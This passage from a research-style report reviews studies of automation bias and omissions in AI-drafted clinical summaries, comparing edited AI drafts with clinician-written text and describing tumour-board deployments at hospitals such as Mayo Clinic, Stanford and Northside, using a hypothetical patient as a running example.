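| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
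|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages appear to cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with faulty advice must have scored about 62% for reasoning on the other three, or 23 points below the control group. This gap may still understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

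At 12.5 minutes a case, the time limit was realistic for someone preparing cases for a board. The cases themselves were much easier to check than a tumour board case, because each was a short, self-contained description. And with errors in half of the cases, an alert physician had a fair chance of becoming suspicious. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the training was useless, only that it wasn't enough. (A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a behavioural nudge intended to reduce automation bias in AI-trained physicians.)

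*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions, so experience with a system's mistakes may not be enough either.

#### Why the trial does not measure the net effect of AI

Both groups in Qazi's trial had AI advice. The 14-point difference is the cost of the planted errors, and it would be a mistake to read it as the cost of using AI. Let *c* be the average score with correct advice, *f* the score with faulty advice, *u* the score without AI, and *e* the share of cases in which the advice is faulty. AI raises the average score if

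(1 − *e*)*c* + *ef* > *u*, which is the same as *e* < (*c* − *u*)/(*c* − *f*).

In the trial, *c* was 84.9 and, on the assumption above, *f* was about 62, but no value was given for *u*. If unaided physicians would have scored 75 on the same cases, AI would help as long as fewer than about 43% of recommendations were faulty. If they would have scored 82, the limit would be about 13%. Both unaided scores are invented, and without the real one, the trial can't show whether AI would be very useful or fairly dangerous.

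*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that did include a group without AI. Fifty physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without AI. The physicians with access evidently made little use of good advice, so relying too little on AI is a problem as well as automation bias. A reviewer who distrusts a draft may delete a correct fact that the board needed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement with GPT-4.

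#### When the AI gives no answer

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured how much worse clinicians did with wrong AI advice than without AI. They gave 259 clinicians in nine American states real cases of acute respiratory failure. For each case, the clinicians had to decide whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could be present in any combination. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it, including three that the researchers chose because the AI was likely to mislead.

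For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing the wrong prediction. They always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may have contributed a little to the drop.

A second group saw a message that the model deferred to the clinician in place of each wrong prediction. This partly restored accuracy, but compared with clinicians who had no AI, these clinicians were significantly more likely to leave a condition untreated when it needed treatment. They had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

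Of the advice experiments, this one comes closest to testing an omission, and its result is discouraging. The clinicians had the patient's history, test results and chest X-ray, and were told that the software was giving no answer, yet they became less likely to act. Omissions in a case summary are usually unmarked. Even a draft that included "kidney function: no recent result" might lead some readers to worry less about Mrs Harlow's kidneys than if they had seen no draft. This is a guess, because a missing prediction differs from a missing fact, but it would be easy to test.

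### Omissions in summaries of patient records

Omissions deserve more experiments. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors by AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. *OmitEHR* (2026) also calls omissions the most common failure in AI summaries of medical records. But no published experiment seems to have removed a decisive fact from such a summary and then measured whether clinicians noticed, or what treatment they chose.

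#### Natural omissions

The nearest substitute is a small study in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that flags possible errors in medical summaries. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI summaries with the source text open. They highlighted every important sentence that the summary had missed and then edited the summary. They did 38 of the 75 reviews without any flags. The summarising model had made the omissions on its own.

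Without flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average. The three individual figures were 70%, 63% and 20%.

In the invented example, the reviewer had to restore 37.5% of the missing facts for the draft to break even. Two of the three clinicians found enough omissions to meet that threshold, but with the third, the board would have been better off without the draft.

The omissions were probably easier to find because the researchers had asked the clinicians to look for missing content and because the sources were short. The transcripts averaged 52 sentences and the hospital notes 115. An unaided review took 11.4 minutes, or 8.4 seconds for each source sentence. At that pace, assuming 20 words to a sentence, reviewing the 25,000 words of notes for a typical skin cancer case in Yim and colleagues' Essen data would take nearly three hours, which is longer than any reviewer will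 spend on one patient.

However, these clinicians had never met the patients, and an oncologist who had met them might do better. The figure for the third clinician may also reflect a different idea of what is important. GPT-5 had drawn up the list of omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide. It agreed with clinicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but they disagreed with each other fairly often. Only about 15% of the sentences that the clinicians highlighted were on GPT-5's list.

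Clinicians also have to add the missing facts they find, since *d* counts facts that end up in the finished summary. When Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck the edited summaries, the omission rate had fallen by only about 12 percentage points. The clinicians apparently noticed many missing facts that they did not add. Some may have decided that a fact wasn't worth the space, which is a legitimate choice in a summary, but the board doesn't learn of the fact either way.

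#### Planted omissions, with AI as the reader

Fox and colleagues planted omissions in consultation notes, but they tested AI judges rather than clinicians. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one flawed note. The flawed note lacked a particular fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in the other 202. The judges scored each note for quality, and a useful judge would score the flawed note lower than the sound one.

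Across eight designs, the judges' success rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. A rate of 0.5 is no better than chance. A hospital therefore can't replace the human reviewer by asking a second model whether anything is missing.

Building the test also showed why similar experiments with clinicians might be hard to run. About a third of the facts in the sound notes appeared in more than one place, so deleting one sentence often left the fact intact elsewhere. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks. If a researcher deleted Mrs Harlow's eGFR from a draft but left the words "chronic kidney disease", the experiment would test whether reviewers follow up a clue. To test whether they notice a complete omission, the researcher would have to remove both.

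#### The missing comparison

In all the human experiments, the clinicians could find the fault using material the researchers gave them or ordinary medical knowledge.

| Study | Faulty items | What the clinician could check against | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts | The patient's message | None |
| Chen and colleagues | None planted | The patient's message and a short case description | The same doctors' own replies |
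| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | The mammogram | None |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | A short case description and the usual reference sources | None |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases with AI | The patient's history, tests and X-ray | The same clinicians' first three cases |
| Bedi and colleagues | Natural omissions only | The full source text | None |

These experiments may overestimate how many omissions a reviewer would catch, because Mrs Harlow's reviewer has to search her whole record. They might also underestimate the number, because none of the participants knew the patients.

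A hospital could test this with cases like hers. One group of oncologists would write the summary from the full record, a second would review a complete AI draft, and a third would review an AI draft with every mention of the kidney disease removed. All three groups would have the full record open and the same time limit. The researchers would count how many finished summaries in each group mentioned the kidney disease and how many oncologists then proposed cisplatin. Most existing experiments lack the first group, so they cannot show whether reviewed drafts are better or worse than what the oncologists would have written themselves.

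## Whether reviewed AI drafts match summaries written by clinicians

Researchers have compared AI and clinician versions of hospital discharge summaries far more often than those of tumour board summaries. Both kinds of summary condense a record for doctors who may not know the patient. But a discharge summary is easier to write because it mostly covers a few days in hospital, while a tumour board may need details from years earlier. The results below therefore probably overstate how well AI drafts would do for tumour boards.

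### Edited AI drafts and edited clinician summaries at NYU Langone

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. They randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. The treating clinicians had already written a hospital course for each admission. A tool built into the hospital's Epic record system then produced a second version, using GPT-3.5 to summarise individual notes and GPT-4 to combine those summaries.

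Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the texts without being told who had written each one. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. They aimed to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of unsupported or wrong statements, which the researchers call confabulations.

| Average per summary | AI draft | Clinicians' text |
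|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the two edited versions. Two attendings judged each pair after reading the record for ten minutes, making 200 judgements. They found the edited AI drafts more complete, by an average of 3.0 on a scale from −10 (clinicians' version much better) to 10 (AI version much better). Conciseness and cohesion did not differ significantly.

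The clinicians' versions contained fewer false statements. The attendings saw no difference in 129 of the 200 judgements, preferred the clinicians' version in 52 (only slightly in 43 of these) and preferred the AI version in 19. They attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The ordering errors probably arose because limits on the models' input forced the tool to work from summaries of summaries, a step that newer models do not need.

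The result on completeness is encouraging, but Small and colleagues did not count omissions by type or rate the potential harm of errors. They defined a complete text as a thorough account of the patient's presentation, treatment and condition at discharge. A summary could meet that definition without mentioning a 14-month-old letter from a kidney clinic, though an attending with ten minutes to read the record might also miss it.

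A resident had also spent three minutes improving the clinicians' text, which would not happen in ordinary practice, so an AI draft that only matched it might be better than what the hospital normally sends out. The residents appear to have edited both versions for each patient, so they could have carried facts from one into the other and made the two more alike.

The ratings are also less certain than their p-values suggest. Two attendings rated each of the 100 pairs, and they gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging. The researchers treated all 200 judgements as independent, even though each pair was counted twice.

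### What a low edit rate means

Small and colleagues conclude from the smaller share of edits that the AI texts were of higher quality than the physicians', but the attendings' ratings do not support this. On the total score for all four qualities, which ranged from −40 to 40, the AI texts scored 1.7 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

The share edited is a simple calculation:

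share edited = characters inserted, deleted or replaced / length of the longer version.

The percentage of characters edited doesn't measure how much a summary's meaning has changed. Suppose a reviewer adds "Her eGFR was 41 in January 2025." to a 2,000-character summary of Mrs Harlow's case. This adds 33 characters, including the space before the sentence, so the reviewer has edited 1.6% of the text. Correcting "kidney function normal" to "kidney function abnormal" takes two characters, or 0.1%. Either edit could keep her from getting cisplatin. Turning the paragraphs into bullet points might change a third of the text without changing any facts.

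*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected details such as names, doses and test results. They also frequently moved text to another heading, broke up long paragraphs and cut repetition.

Length also distorts the figure, because the AI drafts at NYU Langone were longer and the same amount of editing made up a smaller percentage of the text. In absolute terms, the residents changed 21% fewer characters in the AI drafts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.63).

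Even if reviewers only corrected faults, a low edit rate would be ambiguous. If one draft had four faults and another had 12, and a reviewer corrected three in each, the edit rates would be about the same, but the first summary would still have one fault and the second would have nine.

The attendings found the edited AI versions more complete than the edited clinicians' summaries, even though residents had added only a little over half as much text to them. This suggests that less was missing from the AI drafts to begin with. But the attendings also found more errors in the AI versions, which residents had changed less, and this suggests that residents overlooked errors in them. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians under time pressure to make more documentation errors than they do now.

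The larger number of errors left in the AI drafts is weaker evidence of automation bias. The residents could have checked both kinds of text equally carefully and left more errors in the AI drafts because there were more to begin with. Telling these explanations apart would require ratings of the texts before editing, but the attendings saw only the edited versions.

How often doctors keep AI text is no better a measure of quality. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians used drafts from a system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians used AI text in 57% of their final notes across 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), which lists missing details as the main concern. That share is much larger than in most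 of the live pilots of AI replies to patients, but it could reflect either better drafts or doctors' reluctance to discard a summary.

A hospital can learn more by asking about errors directly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which physicians rated 356 AI-drafted visit notes for omissions and three other kinds of error, and scored how much harm each error could cause if uncorrected. The researchers separately analysed the software vendor's figure for the share edited. This approach is sensible, but physicians can report only the omissions they notice.

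### Comparisons that left out the reviewer

In most comparisons of AI and clinician summaries, nobody edited the AI text. These comparisons can suggest whether the AI draft or the clinician's own summary omits more (*a* against *h*), but not which omissions a reviewer would restore. The Northwestern study of pathology reports also used unedited AI summaries and found them more complete than the clinicians'. For other types of document, some comparisons favour the AI summaries and others favour the clinicians'.

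#### Emergency and primary care

Emergency doctors usually open their notes with a single sentence on who the patient is and why they have come. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write this sentence for 99 visits, using the notes from the patient's previous hospital admission. Emergency physicians who did not know which sentences were AI-written gave them higher average scores than the doctor-written ones for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21).

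The result was closer when the physicians chose between the two sentences. They preferred the AI sentence in 50 cases and the physician-written one in 38, and rated the two equally in 11. Excluding ties, they preferred the AI sentence 56.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 66.7%), so an even split remains possible.

The comparison also favoured the AI. The original physicians had written their sentences after seeing the patient, but the raters checked both versions against the old notes that the model had used, so anything a patient had said at the bedside could look invented. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 cases in which the two sentences gave different reasons for the visit, and they still regard the AI's measured advantage as an upper limit. In a tumour board study with the same design, raters would mark an oncologist down for adding something a patient had said in clinic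 that morning.

One rater remarked that each of the two sentences contained something useful that the other lacked. One left out that a patient with a known blood clot was not taking an anticoagulant, and the other did not say which substance was involved. This is a reason to hope that a clinician and a model together could write a better summary than either alone, provided the clinician does more than glance at the draft.

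Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, gave the raters a better reference, the full patient record. Seven British primary care doctors invented 70 records of ten consultations each. GPT-4 and one of the doctors then summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both summaries.

The raters found GPT-4 less likely to omit important information, but they gave the doctors' summaries a slightly higher overall score (7.39 against 7.00 out of 10). The likely reason is that GPT-4's summaries contained more padding, which is a real drawback in a two-minute discussion. Raters agreed that there was nothing superfluous in 91.9% of their assessments of doctors' summaries, but in only 40.5% of those of GPT-4's.

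The blinding largely failed. Raters identified the author about 90% of the time, and all were co-authors of the paper, so a preference for human writing could have affected the overall scores. If so, the finding that GPT-4 omitted less is more convincing, because it goes against that preference. The doctors also spent a median of seven minutes reading each record before writing. They could not do that in a standard ten-minute appointment, so their everyday summaries are probably less complete.

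#### Hospital stays

AI text did worse in two comparisons of hospital summaries. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's tool with GPT-4o at a Dutch university hospital. They switched off editing and had two clinicians rate each of 292 pairs of AI and physician summaries. The AI summaries scored lower for completeness (a median of 4.5 against 5.0) and higher for conciseness, with no significant difference in correctness or total score. Both raters said they would trust the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%.

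Mehri and colleagues examined the 20 AI summaries that raters found least complete. Ten lacked details of the clinical course, nine lacked details of the management plan, and four left out medical history. The raters did not have the patients' records, but a reader can notice most of these gaps from the summary alone. They could have noticed an omission like Mrs Harlow's eGFR only if the physician's version mentioned it. The same limit applies to the finding that the AI summaries contained no hallucinations.

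*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared both kinds of summary for 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Blinded reviewers rated them about equal overall. They found the AI summaries more concise but less comprehensive and more prone to error. The average score for potential harm was low for both, but higher for the AI summaries (0.84 out of 7) than for the physicians' (0.36).

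Summary length may explain part of the difference in results between hospitals. The Dutch AI summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians' summaries, and were less complete. At NYU Langone, the AI drafts were longer and more complete. A hospital that finds its AI drafts incomplete might therefore improve them considerably by raising the word limit. Length cannot explain all of the difference, because GPT-4 omitted less than the British doctors did when both were aiming for 100 words.

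A paper's title can mislead readers about whether anybody reviewed the AI text. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026) call their Spanish reports "AI-assisted", but the raters received them exactly as the software produced them. The raters also knew which reports came from AI, and some of the authors worked for the software's developer. The AI reports scored higher overall (8.14 against 7.30 out of 10) but lower on allergies. In that section, the software tended to use stock phrases that did not make clear whether anybody had checked. A reader could easily take such a phrase as reassurance, as with the line "kidney function normal" in Mrs Harlow's record.

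#### Early omission rates

Older studies found more omissions. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 emergency visits. GPT-4 left out something clinically relevant in 47% of summaries and GPT-3.5 in 50%, although each summary covered only one note, typically about 800 words long. Most omissions were minor, with an average potential harm of 0.67 out of 7. Two omissions, a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement, could have led to permanent harm.

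Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, used a version of Llama 2 to write notes on patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Physicians' notes scored higher than the model's for completeness (4.16 against 4.00 out of 5) and safety (4.50 against 4.06). Llama 2 could process only 4,096 tokens, so a second model first selected the sentences to give it, and facts in the other sentences were left out.

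The tool in the Dutch study could take in 128,000 tokens, so developers now have much less need to discard notes in advance, but AI summaries still omit information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 comments on AI summaries of patients' charts, and the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations.

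### The draft, the edited draft and the clinician's own text

To find out what review adds, researchers need to score the same AI draft before and after editing, and also score a summary that a clinician wrote without the draft. Two recent studies did this and had conflicting results on whether editing helped.

#### Seoul, where editing slightly reduced completeness

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, trained a small model on discharge notes from a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases without the model. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other physicians then rated the physicians' own notes, the unedited drafts and the edited drafts without knowing which was which.

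| Average rating out of 5 | Physician's own note | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited drafts were better than the physicians' own notes on all four measures, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. But editing reduced the drafts' advantage in completeness by about a third, evidently because the physicians shortened the text and cut some things that the raters would have kept. The residents at NYU Langone also removed twice as many characters from the AI drafts as they added. The break-even formula is based on the assumption that a reviewer never deletes a decisive fact, which these results suggest is too optimistic.

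The differences are small, and the study's design may explain some of them. The physicians had written up every case by hand before they edited the drafts, so they may have remembered facts that a new reader would have had to find. Each rater also saw the same draft six times. When Song and colleagues used only each rater's first look at a case, the edited drafts were still significantly more useful than the physicians' notes, but the other three differences were no longer significant.

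Song and colleagues also looked for specific errors and found an omission in six of the 50 drafts (12%). This is far below the 47% that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-4, though the two teams may have set different thresholds for an omission. For each of the six, Song's team checked whether the physicians had included the missing fact in their own notes. The physicians had also left it out in 21 of 36 notes (58%), which the team takes as a sign that the missing facts were not very important.

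That may be right for short emergency visits, but doctors may also leave out a fact because it is hard to find. Most doctors would probably miss Mrs Harlow's kidney letter, yet it matters to her treatment. Song and colleagues also did not look for facts that the drafts contained and the physicians had missed, so the six cases cannot show whether the drafts or the physicians' own text omitted more overall.

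The drafts missed all six of these facts, and the physicians' own notes missed them 58% of the time. Editors would therefore have had to restore more than 42% of the missing facts for the edited drafts to include more of them than the physicians' own notes did. Nobody knows whether they did, because the researchers checked the edited notes only for the one false statement they had found, a description of a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

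#### Kyoto, where editing made a poor draft the best version

In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a Kyoto study, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned eye doctors either to edit AI drafts or to write from scratch. Seventeen doctors each completed a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. Different doctors did the editing and the writing, so none could draw on memory of an earlier attempt at the same document.

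For discharge summaries, the edited drafts scored 7.8 out of 10, the doctors' own texts 6.9 and the unedited drafts 6.0. For referral letters, the scores were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3 respectively. The edited drafts scored statistically significantly higher than the doctors' own texts for the letters (by 1.17 points, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.93) but not for the summaries (0.84 points, −0.24 to 1.91). Editing a draft did not save significant time on either document.

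Only one specialist rated each case, and the raters judged general quality without counting missing facts. Two of the five raters had also written the invented records, which would have helped them spot omissions. But the department had helped to develop the software, so an independent replication would be useful.

#### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is the quality of the drafts. The Seoul model was trained on the hospital's own notes, and its unedited drafts were better than the physicians' notes. The Kyoto system used a small, fast model to fill in templates, and its drafts were clearly worse than what the doctors wrote unaided, so the editors had more to fix. They also took longer, roughly six and a half minutes per discharge summary compared with about half a minute per note in Seoul.

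The pattern fits the concern that reviewers contribute less as drafts improve, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this happens. In both, edited AI drafts scored higher than documents clinicians wrote alone. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* also reports that therapists' progress notes written with AI scored higher than manual notes on every criterion except conciseness.

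These two studies are fairly good evidence that a reviewed draft can match a clinician's own text when the source material is short. In Seoul, the model worked from only two documents per patient, which the developers chose because they were reliable. A tumour board draft may depend on thousands of entries, and neither study tested whether an editor would search a record of that size for something the draft left out.

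| What the researchers compared | Studies | What the comparison can show about review |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited AI draft and clinician's text | Golchini; Shemtob; Mehri | Nothing, because nobody edited the draft |
| Edited AI draft and edited clinician's text | Small | Whether the finished versions are equally good, but not how much editing improved either |
| Unedited draft, edited draft and clinician's own text | Song; Takayama | Whether editing raised or lowered the ratings, and whether the result beats unaided writing |
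| The same three texts, checked against a list of decisive facts from the full record | None of these | How many missing facts reviewers restored (*d*), and whether that was enough |

According to Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone plans a randomised trial that will give the tool to some clinicians and not others, then compare the quality of the two groups' notes and the time spent on them. The trial would compare reviewed drafts with ordinary practice, without the three-minute limit or the extra edit to the clinicians' text. It could also measure *d* if the researchers saved the unedited drafts and listed the decisive facts for a sample of patients.

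## How oncologists use AI summaries in preparation and in live meetings

The comparisons of finished documents mostly used short sources, and doctors edited the drafts under conditions set by researchers. Some hospitals have given AI summaries to the people who prepare real tumour board cases, and Stanford shows them on screen during the meeting. Researchers have mainly measured how long the work takes and what clinicians think of the text. Only one study counted changed decisions, and it tested AI treatment recommendations rather than summaries.

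### Sixteen oncologists and two AI systems

In *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration* (Li, Hall and colleagues, 2026), 16 oncologists prepared patient cases for a tumour board using Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, and HAO, Microsoft's multi-agent system for tumour boards. The researchers analysed what the oncologists asked, how the systems responded and what the oncologists thought of them.

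The oncologists were more willing to adopt HAO, the system built for the task. But they were often overconfident in the AI summaries, and sceptical of the treatments the AI recommended.

This split makes sense. Oncologists can spot a poor treatment recommendation by comparing it with what they would have chosen, but they can't check a summary unless they already know the patient or open the record. Familiarity may also play a part, because many doctors will have used a language model to summarise text but not to plan cancer treatment.

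Their scepticism about treatments had some basis. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which language models' treatment options could complement experts' recommendations but did not match them. Their confidence in the summaries had less basis. In Microsoft's own test of HAO, by Blondeel and colleagues, the drafts completely omitted about 6% of high-importance facts.

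An oncologist who is sceptical of an AI recommendation can still be misled by a gap in the AI summary. Suppose HAO left out Mrs Harlow's eGFR of 41 and recommended cisplatin-based chemotherapy followed by surgery. Her oncologist might reject this plan in favour of radiotherapy but still give cisplatin with it, because the summary didn't mention her reduced kidney function. The oncologist would feel that they had overruled the software, while still relying on its summary to judge whether cisplatin was suitable.

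Trust only roughly predicts how many omissions a reviewer would catch. The students in Skitka's study underrated their aid but still relied on it too much, and an overconfident oncologist might still check a summary from habit or because the hospital requires it. Li and colleagues also compared one AI system with another, so it is unclear whether oncologists would be just as overconfident in a colleague's summary.

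#### Source links and displays of the system's steps

Li and colleagues found that neither source links nor "agent trajectories", which display the steps the software took to reach its answer, brought the oncologists' trust into line with what the systems could do. Source links are meant to correct misplaced trust by letting readers check any statement in seconds.

There are several possible reasons. Links make a summary look well documented even if nobody clicks on them. A reader who checks a few and finds those statements correct may wrongly conclude that the summary is also complete. In the experiment with unmanned vehicles, participants verified the aid less often when it was more transparent, so people may treat a display that explains the system's work as a partial substitute for checking it.

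A display of the software's steps could in theory expose an omission. If it listed every document the software had read, a reviewer might notice that none came from the kidney clinic. But the reviewer would have to know that Mrs Harlow had attended a kidney clinic, and few oncologists will read a list of several hundred documents before a meeting.

Sixteen oncologists is a small sample, but the result deserves some weight because the research team included Matthias Blondeel, lead author of the paper on HAO, and developers have little reason to exaggerate how badly their own system's features failed. The finding is evidence only against using links to adjust trust, and links can still make a false statement quicker to correct.

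### Review times at the Mayo Clinic

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested HAO on past patients from breast, brain, and liver and bile duct tumour boards. According to *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*, the software could use up to 1,000 of each patient's most recent notes, compared with the 30 that Yim and colleagues allowed for two of their datasets. Physicians rated the summaries from 0 to 4 on qualities such as completeness, accuracy, clarity, safety and usefulness. The average score was above 2.8 in every category, but the 57 survey responses came from only five physicians.

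Oncology fellows, doctors training as cancer specialists, needed 13.57 minutes less per patient to review an HAO summary than to write one by hand. In 96% of the survey responses, physicians said HAO would save time. The researchers caution that the fellows already knew the cases, which may have influenced the measured saving. A fellow who has already worked through Mrs Harlow's record can read a draft about her quickly and supply the kidney result from memory, while one who has never seen it would need longer or would have to take more on trust.

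Time saved can also be a misleading measure of a review, because a reviewer who doesn't look for missing facts appears more efficient. If writing a summary took 25 minutes (a hypothetical figure), reviewing the draft would have taken about 11.4 minutes, too little time for a fellow to also search 1,000 notes.

The physicians could also ask HAO for missing details through a chat window. This is an advantage over a fixed draft because asking a question is much quicker than searching a record, but it only helps with facts that a reviewer thinks to ask about. A fellow considering cisplatin might well ask about Mrs Harlow's kidneys, but is less likely to ask whether she has said anything about travelling to hospital. Even the question about her kidneys could get a misleading answer if the software found the line "kidney function normal" before it found the measurement.

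#### Faulty links and gaps in content

The physicians liked the source links, but the evaluation found that some were unreliable and some did not lead specifically to the primary source. For Mrs Harlow, a link to the January clinic note would appear to confirm that her kidneys are normal, while a link to her last laboratory result would show that they aren't. That the physicians liked links with these faults is consistent with what Li and colleagues found about trust, although it doesn't show that the links misled them.

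The summaries were also wordy and lacked some content that particular specialties needed. Different prompts for different boards might fix some of these gaps, as HAO's specialised prompt did in Microsoft's test. The Mayo researchers say their results do not establish that HAO is clinically safe, no worse than manual review, or ready for routine use. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, an August 2026 review, likewise calls it an integration prototype and not a clinically validated platform.

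#### Summaries by email before clinic

The Mayo Clinic already uses a different AI system for clinic appointments, not tumour boards. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes software that emails radiation oncologists at three campuses each morning. The email summarises every patient they are due to see that day and identifies clinical trials that might suit those patients.

*Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) explains that the developers wanted the email to be "high signal" rather than exhaustive, so some omissions are deliberate, and a reader cannot tell which. In a survey after the launch, 55 of the 110 clinicians invited replied, giving average scores out of 5 of 3.89 for satisfaction and 3.43 for usefulness. Those who did not reply may have included people who had stopped opening the email.

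Because the software sends the summaries automatically, the oncologist who uses one also has to review it. Seeing the patient later that day lowers the risk, because she can mention things the summary left out, such as a kidney problem or her family situation. A tumour board cannot correct a summary this way, because the patient isn't there.

The system also archives its summaries, which could make omissions easy to study. Researchers could compare each summary with the note the oncologist wrote after seeing the patient. Some facts found only in the note would be new information from the appointment, but others would have been in the record already and left out of the summary.

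### AI summaries on the screen at Stanford

Stanford has probably gone furthest in using AI summaries during live meetings. In May 2025, Microsoft reported that Stanford saw 4,000 tumour board patients a year and that its clinicians were already using model-generated summaries in meetings. Ellis-Caleo and colleagues describe how the chest cancer board developed its system.

The team began by having people use AI to produce summaries for display at the meeting, but much of the work still had to be done by hand. To reduce that work, the team developed several automated methods, then compared the resulting summaries with physicians' summaries and scored the automated ones against lists of facts. The team then put the final automated tool into use and monitored it.

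Using software to gather notes for a model saves staff time but may remove a useful check. A person who gathers them by hand sees at least some of what goes in, and might notice, for example, a letter from a kidney clinic. When software does this, nobody has to open the record before the meeting unless the hospital requires it. But a person in a hurry can easily leave out the letter, and software may find documents that people miss.

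Monitoring after launch can reveal problems that testing beforehand cannot. One simple method would be for the hospital to record each time someone in the meeting adds a fact missing from the summary or corrects one that is wrong. If Mrs Harlow's nurse mentioned the daily visits, that would count as one omission caught. The tally would be a minimum, since it would exclude any error that nobody in the room noticed or mentioned. The hospital would also have to interpret a falling tally carefully, because it could mean that the summaries had improved or that people in the meeting were paying less attention.

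Kiiskinen and colleagues describe their system, VISTA Architect, which writes notes in this board's standard format and starts each one with the label "AIGen", so everyone can see that software wrote it. Labelling is worthwhile because it is honest, but it may not prompt much checking. In Skitka's second experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every message made no difference to the students' errors.

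VISTA Architect writes and stores the note when it processes the patient's record, before the meeting. If Mrs Harlow had a new kidney test the day before the board met, the note would lack the result unless the software processed her record again. The reviewer would need to check for anything the draft had left out and anything that had happened since it was written.

### A pilot at Northside Hospital

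Northside Hospital in Georgia, United States, reviews about 60–85 cases a week across eight to ten tumour boards. Its clinicians used an AI tool to summarise 100 cases over two months of routine work. Roche's *AI in oncology* (2025) reports that preparation time fell from 20–30 minutes per case to 10–15 minutes. A saving of this size is believable because the Mayo Clinic's was similar and the two hospitals appear to have used different software.

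The total time saved each week is less certain. Roche puts it at about 15 to 21 hours, which is what the hospital would save if every case took 15 minutes less. If every case took 10 minutes less, the hospital would save 10 to 14 hours.

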